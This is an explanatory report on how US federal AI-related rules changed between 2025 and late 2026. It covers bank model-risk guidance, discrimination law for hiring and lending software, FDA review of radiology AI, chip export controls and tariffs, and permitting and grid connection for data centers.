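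The change does little for generative AI, which writes text, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The new guidance covers older kinds of AI model but excludes these, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The regulators call them "novel and rapidly evolving." American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out the hardest questions themselves. A bank with a customer service chatbot is no longer subject to a framework that fitted it poorly, but it also can't point to federal guidance to show that its testing is adequate.

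The best-known AI measure in the securities business was a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in July 2023 and withdrew in June 2025. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to find and eliminate, or neutralize, conflicts of interest in predictive technology that they use with investors, such as an app that nudges customers toward trades that pay the firm more. The SEC said that it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act on the subject. Brokers must still act in retail customers' best interest, and advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, whether a person or a program gives the advice.

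### Hiring, lending and housing

Most civil rights disputes about AI concern disparate impact, in which a neutral practice unintentionally screens out one group more than another. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of disparate impact. If hiring software passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, which falls below that threshold. The employer can then defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires.

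On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact liability the lowest priority they could and to review the regulations that impose it. The order could not repeal the liability itself, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also applies under the Fair Housing Act.

**Hiring.** In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its documents on how discrimination law applies to hiring software. The Labor Department later took down its bulletin on AI and wage law, but neither step changed employers' duties. In September 2025 the commission told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. This reduced the risk of federal enforcement, but workers whose charges the commission closed can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge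 in California let a collective claim proceed in Mobley v. Workday, in which older applicants allege that the company's screening tools rejected them because of age.

**Lending.** In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation matters more here than in hiring because the act doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. The proposal would not change the separate duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which several business groups had told the White House was hard to meet with AI.

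**Housing.** In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its regulation on discriminatory effects and leave the standard to the courts. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still apply to a landlord's tenant-screening software.

In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed, without notice and comment, the parts of its regulations that barred its grant recipients from practices with unjustified discriminatory effects. A police department that uses these grants to buy software for predicting crime is therefore no longer bound by that rule. The repeal applies only to Justice Department grants and doesn't mention any AI product.

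### The Federal Trade Commission

The commission's case against Rytr depended on whether a toolmaker is responsible for what customers could do with its product. Rytr's software could turn a few words into a customer review with details the user had never supplied. In 2024 the commission argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive shoppers, and the resulting order barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025.

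In December 2025 the commission set aside its order against Rytr. It found that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, which was the test in the AI Action Plan. The decision fully lifted the order's restrictions, so Rytr can offer the tool again, but the change was small. A separate federal regulation has banned fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI, since October 2024, so a shop that posts Rytr's invented reviews as genuine still breaks the law.

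Other orders remain, such as a 2023 order that bars the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The commission has kept bringing AI cases under Trump, mostly against companies that exaggerated what their products could do, and in 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What changed, by type

| Type of change | What the agency did | Status | Does a company have to do less? |
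|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule repealed | FTC set aside the Rytr order | Done, December 2025 | Yes, one company |
| Binding rule repealed | Justice Department ended its disparate impact rules for grant recipients | Done, December 2025 | Yes, recipients of its grants |
| Binding rule amended | ONC removed model cards and AI risk management from certification | Final, in effect December 28, 2026 | Yes, makers of certified records software |
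| Binding rule amended | NHTSA eased crash reporting | In effect since June 2025 | Yes, vehicle and driving-software companies |
| Binding rule waived | NHTSA exempted Zoox's demonstration vehicles | Granted, August 2025 | Yes, one company |
| Proposal withdrawn | SEC dropped its predictive analytics rule | Done, June 2025 | No, it never took effect |
| Change proposed | Disparate impact in lending and housing | Proposed November 2025 and January 2026 | Not until a final rule takes effect |
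| Change announced | Vehicle standards that assume a driver | Plans announced September 2025 | Not until a final rule takes effect |
| Guidance changed | FDA on decision-support software | In effect since January 2026 | In practice, makers of some products |
| Guidance changed | Bank regulators on model risk | In effect since April 2026 | In practice, most banks |
| Guidance withdrawn | Labor Department and employment commission documents on AI | Done in 2025 | No, the law is the same |

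Repealing, amending or waiving a binding rule reduces what a company must do, while dropping a proposal only prevents a new duty. Changes in guidance are harder to classify because their effect depends on what the original document did. FDA's old guidance led some companies to seek clearance, so narrowing it saved them that work, but employers saved no comparable work when the Labor Department withdrew its bulletin.

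### A worked example: software that reads scans

Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI tool that looks for internal bleeding on CT scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list.

The new decision-support guidance doesn't help the company, because the tool analyzes medical images and so fails the first test in the statute. FDA can't waive that test, but it can exempt a type of device from 510(k) review. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned for such an exemption on October 22, 2025, and FDA received more than 45 comments, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

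Harrison.ai wanted FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage tools like the one in this example, when the maker met certain conditions. Carey explains in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that a company would have assessed the risk of its own product and designed its own plan for monitoring it after sale. Most commenters opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that it would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, and that developers had trained most imaging models on past patient data and run few forward-looking trials.

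FDA refused on April 1, 2026, arguing that clearing one device doesn't show that a company can develop the next one well. Its best evidence was a group of applications for one type of detection software over several years. FDA had put every one on hold, each partly because of weak test methods or results, even though many of the companies already had a cleared product. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice when the software went wrong. After a mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a false alarm from a cancer without a biopsy.

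A company selling an AI medical device can reduce its later paperwork with a predetermined change control plan, which lets FDA approve updates in advance. FDA updated its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The table lists the main federal requirements for selling such a device.

| Requirement | January 2025 | Early December 2026 |
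|---|---|---|
| **The company** | | |
| 510(k) clearance before sale | Required | Required, since FDA refused the exemption |
| New clearance for major updates | Required, unless FDA approved them in advance | Same |
| Quality system for design and production | Required | Required, but closer to the international standard since February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity plan | Required | Required |
| Reports of injuries and malfunctions | Required | Required |
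| Model card, if a certified records system supplies the tool | Required | Required until December 28 |
| **The hospital** | | |
| Health privacy and security rules | Required | Required, with new duties on patients' access to records |
| No discrimination through decision tools | General ban | Also requires reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk |
| Reports of deaths and serious injuries from devices | Required | Required |

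FDA changed the quality system through a rule it finalized in 2024, under Biden. The rule helps companies that sell abroad because they can follow much the same system in several countries.

The hospital's new duty on discrimination also came from a 2024 rule and has applied since May 2025. The hospital must try to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and then limit the risk that they produce discrimination. The model cards made this easier, and ONC told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that the disclosures could help them comply. After December 28 the hospital will still have this duty but will no longer have a federal right to the information in the model cards.

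The hospital will also have more to do under privacy law. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a rule issued in November 2026 cuts the deadline for giving patients their health records from 30 days to 15. The rule isn't about AI, but it applies to scans along with the rest of the record.

The market has grown despite FDA's review. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that FDA cleared in 2025, about one for every working day. In September 2026, FDA cleared a triage tool for ten conditions on abdominal CT scans (Hall 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Carey's count excludes companies that gave up or never applied, so it doesn't establish that the burden of review is small.

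### Does easier enforcement matter if the law stays the same?

One argument that agency guidance eases the rules is that few companies ever argue about a statute in court. They ask whether they need to file something, what an examiner will look for and how likely an investigation is. FDA's guidance settles whether a software startup needs to file, and skipping clearance can save it months. The FDIC's promise not to criticize banks settles what its examiners will look for.

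Federal enforcement is also hard to replace in discrimination cases, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software made the decision and can't see how it treated other applicants, but an agency can demand the data. When agencies stop investigating, some violations will never be discovered, so a company that uses a biased tool faces less legal risk even though its duties are the same.

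Regulators can learn a lot about an AI system by keeping records of its decisions, as Medicare's own use of AI shows. In a pilot in six states, AI vendors review requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to records described by Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians reversed about 58% of the cases that the software had not approved. This figure covers payment decisions rather than diagnoses and comes from one state. The public knows it only because the government kept records and an advocacy group sued for them.

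But companies can't rely on this kind of relief for long. Private plaintiffs don't follow federal priorities, as Workday found, and many states have their own discrimination laws. American Banker cites a report that lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because there were hardly any in 2021 and the total includes copyright cases, but companies still have to plan for these lawsuits.

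A later administration can also reverse the policy, as happened with the software in the example. In January 2021, days before Trump's first term ended, the health department proposed to lift 510(k) review from several kinds of AI imaging software. The Biden administration dropped the plan after radiology groups objected, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. A company that had built its business on the proposal would still have needed FDA clearance. In 2026, the FDA under Trump turned down a similar idea.

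In lending, a formal rule change protects companies better than a decision by regulators to stop enforcing a rule. The government can sue over a credit decision for up to five years, and the lender cannot use the lack of enforcement as a defense. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if the government later rescinds it. A final change to Regulation B, which implements the Act, would therefore protect a lender for the decisions it made while the change was in force.

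## What stands between a US buyer and computing power?

No federal rule limits how many AI chips an American company may buy for a data center in the United States. The federal chip rules are export controls, which the Commerce Department has loosened in some places and tightened in others since January 2025. These controls affect American companies that build data centers abroad or serve foreign customers. Price and supply are bigger obstacles for companies buying chips for use in the United States.

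### Buying chips for use at home

The Commerce Department's power under the Export Control Reform Act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a company in Ohio is none of these, so the buyer needs no license and files no report. Biden's requirement to report very large clusters, which Trump ended in January 2025, did not limit their size.

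The closest thing to a restriction on American users concerns Chinese chips. In May 2025, Commerce issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists it among three documents the department released the same day. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in goods made or shipped in violation of the export rules. Few American companies wanted Huawei's chips, so the guidance had little effect on them.

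### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Before 2025, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia, much of the Middle East and some other countries, but not to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, would have extended the license requirement to the whole world but relaxed it for favored buyers (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025).

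The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

An exporter would have worked through the rule in this order:

1. **Find the destination's tier.** The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, chiefly China. Everyone else was in the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland and India.
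2. **Look for an exception.** Buyers based in the top tier could receive chips there without a license. A buyer in the middle tier could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without one.
3. **Check the country's cap.** For larger orders to the middle tier, Commerce would presume approval until the country had received about 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, through 2027. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that applications beyond the cap faced denial, and that a country could raise its cap by signing an agreement with the US government.
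4. **Use an authorized operator.** A data center company could apply for a status that freed it from the country caps, in return for meeting security standards.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two types of authorized operator. A "universal" operator had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, and could build in most of the world after one approval. Any company from outside the embargoed countries and Macau could apply to be a "national" operator, which had its own allotment of chips in a particular country. The owner of the chips had to apply. The security conditions included FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data.

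The conditions for universal operators would have constrained American cloud companies most. Universal operators would have had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed at most 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there.

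The rule also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It again made exceptions for companies based in allied countries. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that Commerce also gave cloud providers a list of warning signs to look for when customers trained large models.

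These duties all fell on exporters and on foreign companies that resold or moved the chips. Most were due on May 15, 2025, 120 days after BIS published the rule, and a few of the conditions for authorized operators were due on January 15, 2026. BIS made the exceptions available immediately and counted shipments against the country caps from January 1, 2025, two weeks before publication.

### Eighteen months with an unenforced rule

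On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO noticed that the web page said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process. In its regulatory agenda, Commerce had promised to rescind "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined one, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

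The delay left exporters unsure whether some sales required a license. Since November 2023 they had needed one to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Once Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still covered, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Commerce issued guidance on May 31, 2026, more than a year later, that the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the way Commerce had rolled back the AI Diffusion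 Rule. Properly repealing the rule in 2025 would have avoided this confusion.

Commerce has left a second export rule unsettled. In September 2025 it also applied its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the businesses they own, then suspended that change for a year from November 10, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Chip sellers do not have to follow the wider rule for now, but they may have to start tracing their customers' owners in five weeks.

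On August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center found that the administration had not yet made major revisions to Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. That was fair for most of the world, though Commerce had already relaxed its policy on sales to China. The interim final rule of November 19 then made the finding outdated.

### Building and renting abroad since November 2026

The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), ended the country caps and the control on model weights but kept some other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the parts it kept include a license exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

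The biggest addition restricts renting computing power. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy American chips could therefore rent them in another country. Under the new rule, exporters need a license to supply chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau.

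The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. BIS describes the target as computing power that can train or run advanced models, but a cluster that small would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations at the speed assumed in the earlier example of a training run. The threshold therefore covers much more than frontier training. A cloud company that runs a busy chatbot for a Chinese customer could exceed it. The main exclusion is for recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks.

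The threshold also applies to a group of data centers that share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer across several sites. A company that already has the chips needs a license if it later starts providing that much computing power to Chinese customers. Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that don't "face future export restrictions," which could cut them off from new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's assertions about the legal status of those older arrangements "contestable." The objection is understandable because BIS had told the industry for years that renting computing power was not an export.

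American companies are exempt from the new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling to China, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption doesn't cover renting out the chips, so an American company could ship 1,000 H100s to its own data center in Malaysia without a license but would need one to rent them all to a Chinese AI developer.

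The table compares the rules for an American company.

| What the company wants to do | December 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install chips in Ohio | No license | No license | No license |
| Build a large data center in Japan | No license | No license | No license |
| Build a large data center in Poland | No license | License under a country cap, or authorized operator status | No license |
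| Build a large data center in Malaysia | No license | License under a country cap, or authorized operator status | No license, but the exporter must report |
| Build a large data center in the United Arab Emirates | License | License under a country cap, or authorized operator status | License |
| Rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company | No license for the rental | No license for the rental, but warning signs to check | License |

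An American company is no better off in any of these six cases than it was in December 2024. It faces a new reporting requirement in one and a new license requirement in another. Its position has improved only relative to the AI Diffusion Rule, which never applied in practice. That comparison is still reasonable, because exporters would have had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, if Commerce had done nothing.

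### Serving foreign customers from American servers

The November rule targets data centers overseas. Wiley notes that it narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not, on its face, overturn it. The new license requirement therefore mostly does not cover a foreign customer who rents chips in Virginia, although sanctions and controls on military uses still apply.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. When Trump revoked the Biden order, he removed the instruction behind the reports but left his own earlier order in place. Commerce had not finalized the proposal by then, and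 the proposal appears to have gone no further. As a result, cloud providers have no general federal duty to identify foreign customers, although many collect the information for billing or to comply with sanctions.

### Sales to China and American buyers' place in line

Commerce relaxed one export control on China in January 2026. It had presumed that it would deny licenses for advanced AI chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best product. Exporters still need a license for each sale.

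Some of the conditions, set out in the Federal Register, are meant to protect American customers. An exporter must show that it can meet US demand, allowing for normal lead times, and that chip factories won't divert capacity from American orders. It may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s to American users, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The allowance shrinks as American buyers move to newer chips, so it restricts sales to China most when American demand for the older chip is weak and American buyers least need protection.

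The Senate's version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. It would have been the first statute to give American buyers priority for AI chips, but Congress dropped it from the final law in December 2025. Commerce's conditions are weaker because the seller makes the case that supply is sufficient, and customers still waiting for chips have no right of first refusal.

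### The tariff on one server

Tariffs apply to imports, so unlike export controls they can raise the price of chips used in the United States. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of them, including the H200, and on some products that contain them. He relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff exempts imports for American data centers, startups, research and several other domestic uses.

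If a server with eight H200s had an import price of $300,000, the tariff would add $75,000 if it applied to the whole server. Under the January terms, a company that imports the server for an American data center is exempt and pays no tariff. The tariff also doesn't cover Nvidia's newer and faster chips, which most large developers would rather buy.

The chip tariff exempts most domestic users, so it makes more sense as a charge on sales to China. Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of H200 sales there. Chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the government can collect its share when they enter the US. But the exemption is a decision by the president, who said in January that broader semiconductor tariffs might follow, so a company that plans to buy chips over several years can't count on staying exempt.

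### Chips and memory in short supply

Buyers report that supply is a much bigger obstacle than any of these rules. Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud providers had sold out of its AI chips. A month earlier, the Korean company SK Hynix, one of three that make nearly all the memory for AI chips, said customers had already claimed its entire 2026 production.

Memory limits the supply of AI chips because each one needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the server in the example needs more than a terabyte. Manufacturers make this memory in the same factories as ordinary memory, so as they shift production toward AI, ordinary memory also becomes scarcer, and even companies that buy no AI chips pay more for laptops. Repealing an export rule doesn't shorten the years it takes to build a new memory factory.

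To improve access, the AI Action Plan recommended a financial market in which companies could buy computing power in advance, much as airlines buy fuel. The Wilson Center found that the government had not created one by August 2026. In a related private effort that month, Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements on financing for AI infrastructure. Academic researchers have received more federal help. A National Science Foundation program for sharing computing resources reports that it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Chips also need electricity, which executives at Microsoft and SpaceX have named as a bottleneck.

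### Whose barrier was it?

Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule from the start, and BIS under Trump called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation," as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Critics feared that countries facing caps would turn to other suppliers, who would then catch up with American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Lost sales could eventually hurt American buyers too, because sales abroad pay for research on the next generation of chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google would also have had to plan their foreign data centers around the 7% limit.

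The opposite view is that the rule mostly restricted foreign buyers and the companies that sold to them. Jenner & Block notes that one of its aims was to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The rule set no cap on American buyers at home, and large cloud companies could avoid the country caps by becoming universal operators. When chips are scarce, limiting foreign orders can help domestic buyers, because a chip that can't be sold to the Gulf can be sold in Texas. By this reasoning, ending the rule made American buyers wait longer for chips.

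The second view fits an American company that only buys chips for use at home, although nobody knows how much longer the line became. A cap of 50,000 H100s would not have affected most countries in the middle tier, because they were unlikely to order that many. It would have mattered in places with plans for very large data centers, such as the United Arab Emirates, where exporters needed licenses before the rule and still do. The first view is right for chip sellers and American cloud companies with foreign projects, since they escaped limits that would have applied within two days. But they still face licensing in the places that worry Washington most. In January 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) to prepare for the rule because the concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and the November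 controls support that prediction.

Model developers gained the least from the repeal. The license requirement for model weights would have applied to only a few of them, and after its repeal the government could still use export controls on a finished model, as it did with one of Anthropic's in June 2026.

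## Have permits and power for data centers become easier to get?

No published data show that American data centers get permits or electricity faster than they did in January 2025. Trump has ordered agencies to speed up federal permits, and federal regulators have told grid operators to defend or rewrite their rules for connecting large customers. But most of the approvals a data center needs come from towns, states and utilities. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

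### What a data center needs before it can run

A builder first needs land that the city or county has zoned for data centers, and no federal agency votes on that zoning. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the board of supervisors unanimously rezoned 60 acres for the last part of a 180-acre campus, according to Commercial Property Executive's *180-Acre Data Center Campus Approved Near Richmond*.

Data centers also need air permits for their generators. The backup generators are usually diesel, and some data centers now run gas turbines full time because the grid can't supply them. The permit requirement comes partly from the federal Clean Air Act, but states issue most of the permits. Virginia's environmental agency, DEQ, lists permits for Microsoft, Equinix and QTS, a data center company with a large campus near Richmond.

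Most states issue their own permits for discharging wastewater, but a builder that wants to fill a wetland or stream needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act.

Federal environmental review is a separate step, and many projects don't need it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency must study the effects of a major federal action, such as granting a permit, leasing federal land or financing a project. Building on private land is not a federal action, so a privately funded data center on dry private land usually needs no federal review. Filling a wetland may trigger one, though small fills often qualify for a nationwide permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers has already reviewed for the whole country. No agency appears to publish how many data centers need a review.

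The last step, a grid connection, can take the longest. The utility and the regional grid operator study whether existing lines and power plants can handle the new demand, then build whatever is missing. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* reports waits of up to seven years in some regions.

| Requirement | Who decides | What has changed since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | More local bans and moratoriums |
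| Air permit | Usually the state, under federal and state law | Federal guidance lets some construction start earlier |
| Permit to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | The nationwide permit for commercial projects now mentions data centers |
| Environmental review | A federal agency, if it must approve or finance the project | Agencies have shortened their procedures |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under state and federal rules | Federal regulators have ordered a review, and most of the proposed changes are pending |

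### Executive Order 14318

Trump signed the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) on July 23, 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan. The order cites statutes by section and tells particular officials what to do about each, whereas his Executive Order 14179, signed six months earlier, named one Biden order and two memos as barriers.

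| Law | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA | List existing categorical exclusions (types of action that need no detailed review) and create new ones | 10 days for the list, none for new ones |
| Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act, Superfund law, Toxic Substances Control Act | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should write or change regulations to speed up permits | None |
| Superfund law | EPA should publish guidance on reusing polluted sites | 180 days |
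| Endangered Species Act | Agencies should assess ten years of common construction work together | None |
| Clean Water Act section 404 and Rivers and Harbors Act section 10 | The Army should consider a nationwide permit for these projects | 180 days |

The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, along with the power lines, gas turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Every data center that meets the order's definition therefore qualifies through its power demand, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes qualifying data centers by that threshold.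 The $500 million test matters mainly for suppliers, such as a transformer factory.

The order is vague about the changes that would matter most. Trump told EPA to change regulations under four major statutes but didn't name any specific ones. He couldn't amend the statutes himself, and changing a regulation normally requires notice and comment.

An instruction on financial aid had a more immediate effect on paper. Trump directed agencies not to treat aid as a major federal action when they have little control over how the recipient uses it, and to presume they have little control when the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion data center would thus not normally trigger a NEPA review. The order also told the Commerce Department to start offering loans, grants and tax incentives for data centers.

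Trump also revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. The order offered federal land to companies for building AI data centers if they met certain conditions, including supplying enough clean power to match their use. Revoking it removed no obstacle for companies building on private land, because the conditions applied only to those that chose to build on federal sites. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) fairly describes the revocation as a shift to a more aggressive and expedited strategy, though Biden's order was also meant to speed up construction.

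### What agencies did next

Some federal loosening began before the order. In early 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide NEPA regulations, and the Commerce and Energy departments then rewrote their review procedures. These changes help a data center only if it needs a federal decision.

In September 2025, EPA said that a company could start building the parts of a site that emit no pollution before it has an air permit, and that it would write this into a regulation. A builder could, for example, put up the server hall while the state is still reviewing the generators. This may help more than a NEPA exclusion, because nearly every large data center has generators. But states issue most of the permits, and some have stricter rules.

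The Army Corps renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026 and listed data centers among the projects covered by its commercial development permit. That permit still allows builders to fill at most half an acre of wetland or stream, so a campus that would fill more needs an individual permit.

The administration also offered federal land. According to the Wilson Center, the Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the order, and later chose four for a first round. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power plant. The parties had not signed a final lease by late August 2026, and the project still needed permits and safety reviews.

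The clearest result so far is that data centers have begun to join FAST-41, a 2015 program for large infrastructure projects. Projects in the program still need all their federal permits, but they get a public timetable that covers them, and opponents have two years to sue instead of the usual six. In 2026 an expansion of QTS's Richmond campus became the first data center project to join, and the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio followed.

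QTS already runs four buildings at Richmond and wants to add two. The Permitting Dashboard's public timetable, *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)* (2026), lists the Army Corps as the lead agency and April 1, 2026 as the posting date. In June, the agencies had finished none of the four reviews and expected to finish them all by June 11, 2027, about 14 months after the posting. QTS expects to start construction by January 2028, according to the federal Permitting Council.

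Fourteen months may be quick for four federal reviews, but the date is a forecast and there is no earlier QTS project to compare it with. The Wilson Center found that the most visible progress on infrastructure was in permitting and site selection, but it found no completed data centers, delivered power or measurable drop in permit or connection times that it could attribute to the Action Plan. It blamed this mostly on building in America having become harder over decades, which seems right for a program one year old. A fair test would compare the time from application to approval for similar projects before and after the order, but agencies haven't published those figures.

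### The grid

Federal action could matter most for power, though the federal government shares control over it with the states. States regulate retail electricity sales and the siting of most power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates transmission between states. It also approves regional grid operators' tariffs, which set binding terms and prices for using the lines.

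In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write rules that would speed up grid connections for large customers. White & Case, a law firm, traces the request to a rarely discussed power in the department's founding statute. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered all six regional operators under its authority to show that their tariffs were fair to data centers and other large users, or change them. These operators serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, according to CSIS. White & Case notes that FERC left the original rulemaking open for regions without such an operator. Most of Texas has a separate grid outside FERC's reach.

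FERC gave each operator 60 days to answer on five subjects:

- how it studies requests for service, and whether newer transmission technology could help;
- how it keeps the cost of new lines from shifting to other customers;
- how it treats data centers built beside their own power plants;
- what service it offers to customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained;
- how it studies new power plants meant to serve a nearby data center.

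FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, in its order to PJM, the grid operator for the District of Columbia and 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. That is half the threshold in Trump's Executive Order 14318, so FERC's changes could help smaller AI projects that the executive order leaves out.

The June orders changed nothing by themselves, because they neither amend a tariff nor prescribe rules that operators must adopt (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). Operators could ask for 90 more days, which moved the deadline to mid-November, according to a timetable from RMI, an energy research group. Five had submitted changes by November 19 (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026).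 The timetable allows comments until about December 15, so FERC is still some way from approving most of the changes.

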